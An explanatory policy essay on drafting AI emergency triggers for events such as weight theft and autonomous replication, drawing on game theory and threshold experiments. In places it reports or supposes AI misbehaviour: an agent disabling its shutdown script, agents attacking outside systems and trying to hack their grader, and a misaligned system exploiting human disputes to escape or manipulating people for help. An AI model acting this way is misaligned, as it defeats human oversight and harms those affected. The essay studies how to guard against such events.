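# Specifying AI emergency triggers that rival factions cannot plausibly dispute

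## What an emergency trigger is and how parties dispute one

An emergency trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that requires the parties to take a specified action if a specified event occurs. Stock exchanges use such rules to halt trading when prices fall too far, and the World Health Organization uses one to declare international health emergencies. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, companies and governments began to propose similar rules for artificial intelligence. The proposed events include the theft of an advanced AI model and the discovery that a model has copied itself onto computers without authorization. Companies might then have to pause training new models, or governments might have to warn one another. A rule like this works only if the parties accept that the event has happened, and some will have strong reasons not to.

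A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run it. A thief can steal the weights by copying them, which leaves the originals in place. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run models. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication.

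Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains resources and runs working copies of itself without human authorization. It would have to obtain its own weights, rent or break into hardware, and keep the copy running there. Loss of control is the broader term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) quotes and adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which applies the term to situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

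### The four parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a certifier and a mandated response. The indicator is the thing that someone observes or measures. The threshold is the value or condition of the indicator that meets the trigger. The certifier is the person, body or automatic procedure that rules on whether this has happened, and the mandated response is what the parties must then do. An invented rule will serve as the running example:

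> If two of three certifying institutes find a frontier model running on hardware its developer does not control, all parties suspend new large training runs for 14 days.

| Part | In the sample clause |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The hardware on which copies of a frontier model run |
| Threshold | At least one copy on hardware the developer does not control |
| Certifier | Three institutes, any two of which suffice |
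| Mandated response | All parties suspend new large training runs for 14 days |

The clause applies based on where a model runs, regardless of whether a foreign agency stole the weights, an employee leaked them, or the model replicated autonomously. The institutes therefore do not need to prove anyone's intent. The drawback is that the clause prescribes the same response to rather different dangers.

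Many schemes that resemble triggers lack some of these parts. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5. Isolated incidents in deployed systems put the world at level 2, and multiple incidents "showing consistent patterns" put it at level 3. The scale gives analysts indicators and rough thresholds, but no level obliges anyone to act, and two honest analysts could disagree about what makes a pattern consistent.

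The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 has a similar gap. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave an indicator when he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its models. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

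The severity of the response affects how much certification it needs. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety systems in refineries and chemical plants halt a process when hazardous conditions appear. An instrument reading serves as the certification, and no hearing is held. Gruetzemacher would use comparable "circuit-breakers" that are automatic and quick to reset for accidental losses of control. Against an AI system that actively resists, he prefers measures that officials authorize step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

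His most drastic measure is the emergency shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for it because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He calls instead for very high confidence and the highest political approval, though he concedes that such confidence may take time to reach. The 14-day suspension in the sample clause is milder, but a developer in a close race may still consider it severe.

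### Why parties settle the rule beforehand

Before an emergency, no party knows whose model will be found on unauthorized hardware or who will be leading the field at the time. The suspension might hurt any given party or its rivals, so each can judge the clause more or less on its merits. Once the emergency begins, the parties know how the suspension will affect them, even before they look at the evidence. A developer two days from starting a large training run knows it will lose a lot, while a competitor three months behind knows it will gain.

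In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training for six months, with no agreed condition or means of checking compliance. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that frontier developers build a verifiable mechanism for slowing or pausing together if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* described this as asking the industry to agree on a brake before it needs one. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The sample clause lifts the suspension after a fixed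 term, because an open-ended one would invite a second dispute about whether the danger had passed.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. If so, governments will sign demanding triggers only after an event of the kind the triggers were meant to catch, which is a serious objection to planning them in advance. This seems plausible for triggers that require drastic responses, which few governments would promise in quiet times. But a crisis can create urgency without agreement on what has happened, and a government that denies the crisis will not feel pressure to act. It may be realistic to draft the rule before a crisis and expect governments to adopt it after one.

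Little such drafting had happened by mid-2025. A study for the research organization RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

### Disputes of fact, classification and authority

In a dispute of fact, a party denies that the event happened. Suppose two institutes report that a frontier model is running in a data center abroad. The model's developer may reply that the institutes found an imitation trained on the real model's outputs, or that a rival planted the files. If the state where the data center is located refuses to admit inspectors, the question stays open.

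Evidence settles such disputes, but sometimes nobody has any. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that a developer may see its weights leave its servers but be unable to see the harm that follows elsewhere. They therefore propose that a few kinds of event, including weight theft, trigger international escalation without proof of harm. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that states must always report. The sample clause likewise requires no proof that the stray model did damage, so parties cannot dispute the trigger by contesting the damage.

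In a dispute of classification, a party concedes the event and denies that it counts under the rule. Nearly every noun in the sample clause offers an opening:

- **"Frontier model."** The developer may have released a stronger model last month and may argue that the stray one no longer qualifies.
- **"Hardware its developer does not control."** Developers rent servers from cloud companies, and it is debatable whether a rental contract amounts to control. Some developers also publish their weights so that anyone can run the model. On a literal reading, publishing a frontier model's weights would meet the trigger as soon as a stranger ran it.
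- **"New large training runs."** A developer that hears a finding is coming can start its next run a day early and call it an old one.

Loss of control would be harder still to classify because, as Gruetzemacher notes, it has no generally agreed definition. Suppose an AI agent disables its own shutdown script and keeps working until an engineer stops it an hour later. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 counts the subversion of shutdown mechanisms as a loss-of-control scenario, according to the summary by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the episode would not count, because regaining control was easy. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three degrees. The episode would probably fall under the mildest, "deviation", which covers harm or inconvenience too slight or brief to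 rank as a national-level event. If an agreement referred only to "loss of control", a party could choose whichever definition suited it.

People dispute real events in the same way. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He thinks dismissing it is a mistake, but people can do so without denying any facts. Drafters can prevent such arguments by using narrower, more measurable terms, though each narrowing leaves some dangerous events outside the rule.

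A dispute of authority challenges the certifier's right to decide, rather than the event or its meaning. Under the sample clause, the losing party might object that two of the institutes depend on a rival government for funding, or that they relied on documents they had no right to see. The two-of-three rule gives some protection because a faction must capture two institutes before it can force or block a finding.

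Treaty drafters tend to give the decision to a council. Under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an Executive Council determines whether a party has violated the agreement. That party has five days to answer a request for clarification, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This arrangement formally settles who decides, but it also gives parties a reason to compete for seats on the council.

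People can agree about the danger and still disagree about who should have authority over it. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race made harm more likely. But he objected to the industry policing itself, and noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

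A determined party will use every kind of denial at once. It might claim that the model never left its servers, that even if it did, it was not a frontier model, and that in any case the institutes had no authority to rule on it. Better forensic evidence can refute only the first claim.

### Who has a stake in the answer

A faction here is any party whose interests the response would help or hurt. Rival states are the most obvious example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that shares this view will be very suspicious of any finding that would stop its own companies, while a government that is behind in AI may accept the same finding too readily.

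The wording of the US–China channel could itself cause a dispute. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the White House referring to "SI incidents" and China's State Council to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, so for now the two phrases mean the same thing. But a later administration could read "super intelligence" in its older, much narrower sense of AI far beyond human ability, and conclude that an awkward incident did not qualify.

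Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that competing developers can either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk loss of control. A laboratory that pauses alone achieves little for wider safety because its competitors carry on, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that summarizes Anthropic's proposal. This helps explain why more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). A developer may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still fight any finding against its own model.

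Rival political factions also exist within countries. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three US state laws on frontier AI, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), called recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". Later that month Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of a White House gathering of technology executives as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A certified emergency would vindicate one of these camps and embarrass the other, whatever the institutes had found.

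Some factions gain from a false alarm. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such agreements might end, considers treating a lack of AI incidents as weak evidence that restrictions could loosen. It warns that anyone who wanted to keep the restrictions could instigate incidents. This is a form of gaming, which means arranging conduct or records so that the trigger is met, or not met, without the matching change in danger. Under the sample clause, a laggard could steal a rival's model, run it on rented servers and wait for the institutes to find it. Their finding would be true and the theft would itself be a real danger, but the thief would benefit from the suspension that followed.

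An AI system might also benefit from human disagreement. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would only need to prolong the argument about whether it had escaped, not win it. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape in which a capable system still depends on identifiable computers and has not yet set up spare copies elsewhere. A week of dispute over what counts as "control" could use up that period. He also lists a society that is "unable to collectively decide" to switch off its AI systems as one way of losing control by accident.

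Such a system might get help from people it had deceived or paid, or from people who depended on it or believed it deserved to run free. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can identify vulnerable users and target them with manipulative strategies, and they list recruiting human help among the behaviors to watch for. By Amodei's account, the agents in the July 2026 incident tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. A certifier's computers would be a similar target with more at stake. This is reason enough to prefer certifiers whose evidence does not pass through the system under investigation, although none of it shows an AI system exploiting a political quarrel over its own escape.

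### What "cannot plausibly dispute" means

No rule can stop a party from denying a finding, even one supported by photographs or the party's own logs. The standard here is therefore lower than universal agreement. A faction cannot plausibly dispute a trigger if its denial would not convince informed third parties. These are people and bodies that can judge the evidence, have access to enough of it, and have no large stake in the response, such as governments outside the rivalry, independent scientists or courts. Their opinion matters because they can penalize a denial by withholding trade or trust from the party that persists in it.

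The standard requires a lot of openness. If the two institutes publish only their conclusion, a neutral government has to choose between their word and the developer's, and the developer's denial remains plausible even when it is false. Publishing measurements that a laboratory in a third country can repeat makes denial harder, because the developer then has to explain that laboratory's result as well.

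## Formal arguments: when denying a trigger pays

A party that knows a finding is true may still gain by denying it. A small model, offered only as an illustration and with invented numbers, shows when. Let N be the party's net cost if the mandated response goes ahead, and q the chance that disputing the finding blocks that response. Let p be the chance that others expose a false denial, and L the loss the party then suffers, for example in trade or trust. Disputing saves the party qN on average and costs it pL, so it pays to dispute when

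> qN > pL

Take q = 0.3, p = 0.8 and L = 1. If the party would lose 2 from the response, disputing avoids a loss of 0.6 on average but adds a loss of 0.8, so the party does better to accept the finding. If the party would lose 20 and the evidence is equally good, disputing avoids a loss of 6 on average and still adds only 0.8, so the party does better to dispute.

Better evidence raises p, but p cannot go above 1. Even if exposure is certain, the party gains by disputing whenever N is greater than L/q, which is about 3.3 here. With p at 0.8 the break-even point is about 2.7, so perfecting the evidence prevents a dispute only when N is between 2.7 and 3.3. If N is 20, the party will deny the finding even though it expects to be exposed.

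Drafters can also change the other three quantities. If N is 20 and p is still 0.8, they would have to raise L from 1 to 7.5 or cut q from 0.3 to 0.04 to deter denial. They could also lower N by choosing a milder response or compensating whoever it hurts. L can only be raised so far, because a party that faces a heavy penalty for denial can leave the agreement instead. A notice period makes leaving less effective as a way to avoid the response. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a cap on training compute. If the sample clause included such a term, a party that gave notice on the day of a finding would still be bound for the whole 14-day suspension.

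Starting the response immediately also weakens the incentive to dispute. If the suspension begins on the day of the finding and an appeal takes ten days, a successful appeal avoids only the last four days of the suspension. The break-even cost then rises from 2.7 to about 9.3. However, a developer who is right to object still loses ten days.

### When stronger evidence does stop denial

The model's weakest assumption is that q is fixed. Better evidence should lower q as well as raise p, because third parties who find the evidence convincing are less likely to let a denial succeed.

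*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) studies a case in which this happens. An industry can pay for reports that its pollution is harmless. Citizens mistakenly give these reports the same weight as independent research, and the government regulates according to what citizens believe. While scientists think harm unlikely, the industry spends nothing. As scientists become more worried, the industry spends more and more to hold public belief at a level that suits it. Past a critical point, persuasion costs too much and the industry abruptly stops paying for reports.

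Their formula shows why the cost grows. Suppose each report cuts the odds that citizens assign to harm by a factor of four, and the industry wants citizens to put the chance of harm at 20%. The industry needs one report if scientists put the chance at 50%, two at 80% and three at 94%. The benefit of lighter regulation does not grow to match.

Strong enough evidence can therefore end denial if the outcome depends on persuading someone. It will do less if the outcome depends on votes in a council whose members have already chosen sides. In the model, denial is also most intense shortly before it collapses, so a loud campaign against a finding is poor evidence that the finding is weak.

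A party can also attack the certifier's reputation rather than the evidence. *Merchants of Doubt* (2016) models how a firm profits by creating doubt about scientific information when policymakers rely on expert organizations and face a fixed cost of acting. Because of that fixed cost, the firm only has to lower confidence enough that acting no longer seems worthwhile, without convincing anyone that the experts are wrong. When a trigger mandates a severe response, a party can use the same strategy by disputing the certifier's authority.

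### What denial adds to the cost of an agreement

Most formal work on AI agreements covers cheating but not disputes over whether anyone has cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a following one. In the worked example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, and 1.0 if it advances secretly but the other finds out in time and resumes the race. With these values, cheating is no better than complying once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%.

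Gan's game starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects that starting point for a race to superintelligence, arguing that a state would break an agreement only if it thought another state was probably breaking it. Verification then has to keep trust above a critical level, which is always short of certainty. The two works give different reasons why states cheat, but both conclude that imperfect verification can be enough.

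That conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that monitoring produces "a truthful public finding", which nobody disputes. If a cheating country could block the response 30% of the time by denying the finding, the chance of detection would have to rise from 32% to about 45%, according to a rough estimate based on the example's payoffs.

The extra detection shortens the time for which monitoring is worthwhile. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program needs less and less time to catch up, and monitors have to work harder to find it in time. Eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs what the countries gain by cooperating. This happens after about 19 months in the original example, but in the fourth month when denial is added.

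The dates show that a modest chance of successful denial can remove most of the time an agreement would otherwise last, though they are not forecasts because the payoffs are invented. The loss would be smaller if the injured country could respond alone, since it would need to convince only itself. But the sample clause requires every party to suspend training, including the one that denies the finding.

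### False alarms and agreement between certifiers

Denial is more plausible when findings are often wrong, and findings about rare events are wrong more often than the accuracy of the test suggests. Suppose the event in the sample clause is under way in 1% of checks, and an institute detects 90% of real events and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other checks. Over 10,000 checks, it detects 90 of the 100 real events and raises 198 false alarms in the other 9,900 checks. Only 90 of its 288 alarms, or about 31%, are correct.

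A developer that denied every such finding would be right more than two-thirds of the time. If the institutes make errors independently, requiring two of three to agree would make those denials right much less often.

| Rule for a finding | Real events found, out of 100 | False findings, out of 9,900 | Chance that a finding is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institute | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Any one of three | 99.9 | 582 | 15% |
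| Two of three | 97 | 12 | 89% |
| All three | 73 | fewer than 1 | 99.9% |
| Two of three, all making the same errors | 90 | 198 | 31% |

The two-of-three rule detects more real events than a single institute does and produces far fewer false findings. Requiring unanimity makes a finding almost certain to be right, but it would miss more than a quarter of real events, and a faction could block any finding by capturing one institute.

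The gain comes entirely from the institutes' independence. If all three rely on the same developer's logs, a faulty entry showing a copy of the model on an outside server will lead them all to the same wrong conclusion. Their agreement then adds no evidence beyond the first report, and the chance that the finding is right falls back to 31%. A developer can also mislead all three by deleting the log entry for a real escape.

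Partial dependence also makes findings less reliable. If one-tenth of each institute's false alarms come from a source that misleads all three, the chance that a two-of-three finding is right falls from 89% to about 77%. Separate staff add little independence if the institutes all rely on the same data, so they would do better to use different kinds of evidence, such as the outside server itself, records from the company that rents it out, and the developer's logs.

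Even independent agreement can be unreliable when the event is very rare. If the event is under way in only one check in a thousand, a two-of-three finding is right about 45% of the time. The institutes could then treat the first agreement as a reason to inspect more closely, and respond only after a second test. This delay may be acceptable if a stolen model is sitting on a server, but not if it is spreading.

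### Rules, standards and gaming

So far we have assumed that everyone knows what counts as the event. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) analyzes the choice between fixing a law's content before people act and settling it afterwards. A speed limit of 90 kilometers per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard, because a court decides after an accident what speed was safe. Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less to interpret and apply.

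A standard for emergency triggers, such as requiring a response to "a serious loss of control", could save drafters years of work on definitions that nobody may ever use. But someone would then have to decide what "serious" means during the emergency, when every party knows what it stands to lose from the answer.

Kaplow also compares how far rules and standards cover too much or too little. The sample clause has both faults. It would stop training everywhere because a nearly obsolete model had leaked to a hobbyist, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that had escaped its operators' supervision inside the developer's own data center, because the developer would still control the hardware. A standard could distinguish these cases, but applying it would lead to a dispute about classification.

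*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a similar trade-off between how verifiable a condition is and how accurately it tracks the real level of risk. It puts accuracy first for decisions about when to relax limits on AI, which can wait for months of deliberation. The case for putting verifiability first is stronger in an emergency, because an accurate condition offers little protection if nobody can apply it in time.

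But precise rules are easier to game. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A developer that knows exactly where a threshold lies can rearrange its work to stay just below it.

Limits on training compute are an obvious target. Four of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer planning a run three times that size could divide it into four parts, each below the limit, and combine the results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring". It warns that newer training methods make the practice more feasible and that detection will be hard unless cloud companies share information, though it describes the likelihood of anyone trying as uncertain.

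Drafters could count all the computing that contributes to one model. This closes the simplest loophole, but developers could then argue about whether two related systems are one model. A second, lower threshold makes it more work to evade the rule by splitting a training run. The strictest of the four proposals prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires licensing or monitoring above 10²². A developer would have to divide a run at the upper limit into at least a hundred parts to keep each part from exceeding the lower one.

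A party can also redescribe an event without changing its conduct. Suppose the institutes find a frontier model on a rented server abroad. The developer says its own staff put the model there to test whether it could copy itself, and produces a plan dated last month. The explanation may be true, since developers do run such tests. The institutes cannot tell which happened by examining the server, because a test and an escape may leave the same files.

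One remedy is to require developers to register tests with the institutes beforehand and to treat any unregistered copy as an event, whatever its purpose. The institutes then only need to check the register. But some honest developers will forget to register, and some dishonest ones will describe their tests so broadly that almost any escape would be covered. Each entry would need to name the servers and set an end date.

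When a trigger depends on a developer's own monitoring, the developer can also avoid a finding by monitoring less. An agreement can address this by making the absence of required records a violation in itself.

These cases suggest comparing indicators by how difficult, wasteful or risky it would be for a party to change the reading without changing the danger. Writing a false date on a test plan takes almost no effort. Dividing a training run takes engineering effort and may waste compute. Stealing a rival's model to set off the sample clause is risky because the institutes might identify the thief.

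### Uncertainty about where danger begins

A clear threshold can also help parties cooperate in the first place. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, asks whether the fear of a climate catastrophe could hold a treaty together without strong enforcement. In his model, each country decides how far to cut its emissions. Every cut slows gradual warming slightly for everyone, and each further unit costs the country more than the last. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss, X.

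In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together cut 600 units, or 30 each, to avoid catastrophe. Without that threat, a country acting in its own interest would cut only one unit. Cutting 30 instead leaves it 420.5 worse off, not counting the catastrophe. But if everyone knows that the threshold is exactly 600, any country that falls short brings on the catastrophe and suffers a loss of X. It will therefore do its share if X is at least 420.5 and it expects the others to do theirs. Barrett calls this a coordination game, and a treaty can create that expectation.

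Uncertainty about the damage hardly changes this result. Countries in the model care about average outcomes, so an even chance of losing nothing or 1,000 has the same effect as a certain loss of 500, and they will still cooperate.

Uncertainty about the threshold is much more harmful. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 500 and 700. To be safe, the countries must cut 700 units, or 35 each. A country that cuts one unit less raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 200, yet it saves the full cost of its most expensive unit. By Barrett's payoff formula, a country would keep to its 35 units out of self-interest only if X were at least 6,800. Acting together, the countries would find complete safety worth the cost once X reached about 113. If X is between those figures, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

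Barrett's table gives a higher requirement for this case, 11,560. It also shows the requirement jumping from 421 to 8,703 when the threshold is known only to lie between 590 and 610, and Barrett concludes that even slight uncertainty is very damaging. But his payoff formula gives a requirement of only about 590 for that narrow range, which does not support the jump. Wide uncertainty is damaging under either calculation, and laboratory experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) support the general theory.

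The uncertainty is wide for AI, where the four proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand and compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Parties might agree that loss of control would be catastrophic and still fail to restrain themselves, because no single training run seems likely to cause it.

Drafters cannot remove this uncertainty by writing a number into a treaty. Crossing Barrett's natural threshold causes the catastrophe itself, whereas exceeding a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP has no effect unless the parties respond. Barrett jokes that a "Doomsday Machine", set to cause a catastrophe at a specified level of greenhouse gases, would solve the cooperation problem. An emergency trigger is a much milder version of this device that also attaches a known consequence to a known threshold.

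Disputes weaken that device in different ways. If parties expect denial to block the response 30% of the time, the expected consequence shrinks by 30%, but what remains may still deter them. If they cannot agree on what the line means, each can again go a little further and hope that it does not count. For limits on what parties may do, Barrett's theory therefore gives drafters a reason to put more effort into definitions than into harsher penalties.

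### Domestic politics and sincere disagreement

All these models simplify the parties. The denial inequality treats a government as a single decision-maker that loses when others expose it. But a president may lose trust abroad and gain votes at home by rejecting a foreign institute's finding. If the gain at home cancels the loss abroad, L is zero and denial is worthwhile at any positive N, provided it has some chance of working.

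*Political Scandal*, a formal study of accusations between two parties, shows how domestic rivalry can also make findings less informative. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, either party in the model can report a politician's real misconduct, deny it or invent it. Greater polarization makes scandals more likely but reduces what voters can learn from them. The model is not about AI, but an opposition party that called every software failure an AI emergency could make a real one easier to dismiss.

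The inequality also assumes that the party knows the finding is true. A developer that believes its model never escaped will think nobody can expose its denial as false, so it will put p close to zero and object even when the response would do it very little harm. Its objection may be reasonable, given how often a single institute's alarm would be wrong in the earlier example.

Parties may also agree on the facts but disagree about the risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that governments and an expert council might give different weight to mass unemployment and rogue AI systems, or differ in how cautious they are. The paper predicts that governments would see a council's power to settle such questions as a limit on their sovereignty, and so be less willing to join. Narrow factual indicators avoid some of this conflict because the certifier does not have to decide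 how dangerous the event is.

A heavy penalty for denial would therefore discourage honest objections along with dishonest ones. An agreement could instead penalize conduct that is hard to excuse as a mistake, such as falsifying logs or refusing access to a server, and leave parties free to dispute the finding.

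## Experiments on whether clear thresholds produce agreement

Barrett's theory predicts that countries will cooperate to avoid a catastrophe if they know exactly where it begins, and will usually fail to if they don't know. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, he and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game for real money.

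The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool; the first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a certain number of chips themselves. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

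An equal share of the 150 chips cost each player €6. A player who bought none while the other nine bought their shares would save €6 but earn €0.75 less from the pool and lose €15, so buying a share was the better choice as long as the others did. Eight of the ten groups reached 150 chips. The other two fell short because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised.

In another version, a computerized spinning wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after the players had bought their chips. All ten groups suffered the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran both versions with an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20. Altogether, 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, compared with none of the 20 that didn't. Groups facing an unknown threshold proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but bought fewer than 80.

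Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. This is encouraging for AI agreements, since nobody knows how much damage an escaped model would do. But even the smallest possible loss in the game, €10, was more than the €5.25 a player could gain by buying nothing, whereas some parties to an AI agreement may think there is no loss to avoid.

### How narrow the range had to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges to their earlier results. Each version had ten groups of ten players.

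| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average bought by a group | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

Cooperation recovered only partially, and only when the range shrank from 20 chips to 10. When the range was 140 to 160, the highest group total was 139, so no group reached the bottom of the range. When the range was 145 to 155, six of the groups stopped slightly short of 155, which left them a 30% to 80% chance of escaping the loss.

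In the model, the sudden change comes from how much one more €1 chip returns to the player who buys it. If the range is 20 chips wide, an extra chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by one in 20, which is worth €0.75, and earns another €0.05, for a total return of €0.80. If the range is 10 chips wide, the same chip returns €1.55. The player breaks even when the range is 15.8 chips wide, or about 5% either side of 150.

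That 5% depends on the game's payoffs. If the loss had been €95 instead of €15, even the range of 100 to 200 would in theory have been narrow enough. Parties could therefore tolerate a vaguer threshold for an AI emergency, but only if they believed the loss would be enormous.

In these games the uncertainty stayed the same throughout, whereas in a real emergency the evidence may improve as time runs out. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Players started with $40 each and played ten rounds in groups of six. If a group's total contributions fell below a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240,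 only three of ten groups contributed at least $120.

Other groups began with the same wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference, and four of ten groups reached $120. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions in the second half, and seven of ten groups reached $120. But with so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. Only two of the seven contributed the $132 needed to guarantee their safety.

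### What AI parties could dispute and players could not

In all these games, a computer counted the contributions, showed them to everyone and calculated the losses. When one group that knew the threshold bought 136 chips, its members could not dispute the total, the way chips were counted or the computer's authority to decide. Even when the threshold was uncertain, all the players saw the result of the wheel spin that set it.

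Under the sample clause, three institutes would do what the computer did, and each party would have to carry out the suspension itself. The parties may also disagree about basic facts from the start. Chatham House lists such disagreement, among allies as well as rivals, as one of the barriers to AI governance.

The experiments therefore support only the claim that a precise threshold helps people coordinate when they already accept the measurement. They provide no evidence that a state would accept a certifier's finding. The players also had identical costs and losses, unlike rival AI developers.

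The two failures at a known threshold may be the most useful result for drafters. One person's broken promise was enough to make a group of ten fail, although everyone understood the rule and nobody disputed the count. A clause that works only if every party suspends training has the same weakness.

### Evidence against one's own side

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, studied whether people accept figures that their political side would dislike. They showed 1,111 US adults a small table of invented results. Some participants read about a cream for skin rashes and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

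The tables were easy to misread. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, and it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the figures support gun control. A hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 would conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

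Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on the skin cream question. On the handgun ban question, people who were weak at reasoning with numbers were 25 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Among people who were strong at it, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers look harder at figures that seem to go against their side and accept welcome ones too quickly.

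If so, a certifier would have reason to worry, because the officials and scientists who examine its findings will be highly numerate. But most attempts to replicate the result have failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, gave 2,355 Americans tables with the same numbers on gun control and four other divisive topics. More numerate people interpreted the tables better, whichever side the figures favored.

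Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. The success was Nurse and Grant's *I'll See It When I Believe It* (2019), which used an Australian sample and figures about climate change. The failures include Connor, Sullivan and colleagues' *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2020).

A smaller bias that does not depend on numeracy has been replicated more consistently. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, also found a general bias of this kind but could not reproduce the effect of numeracy.

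Even this bias does not appear on every divisive topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

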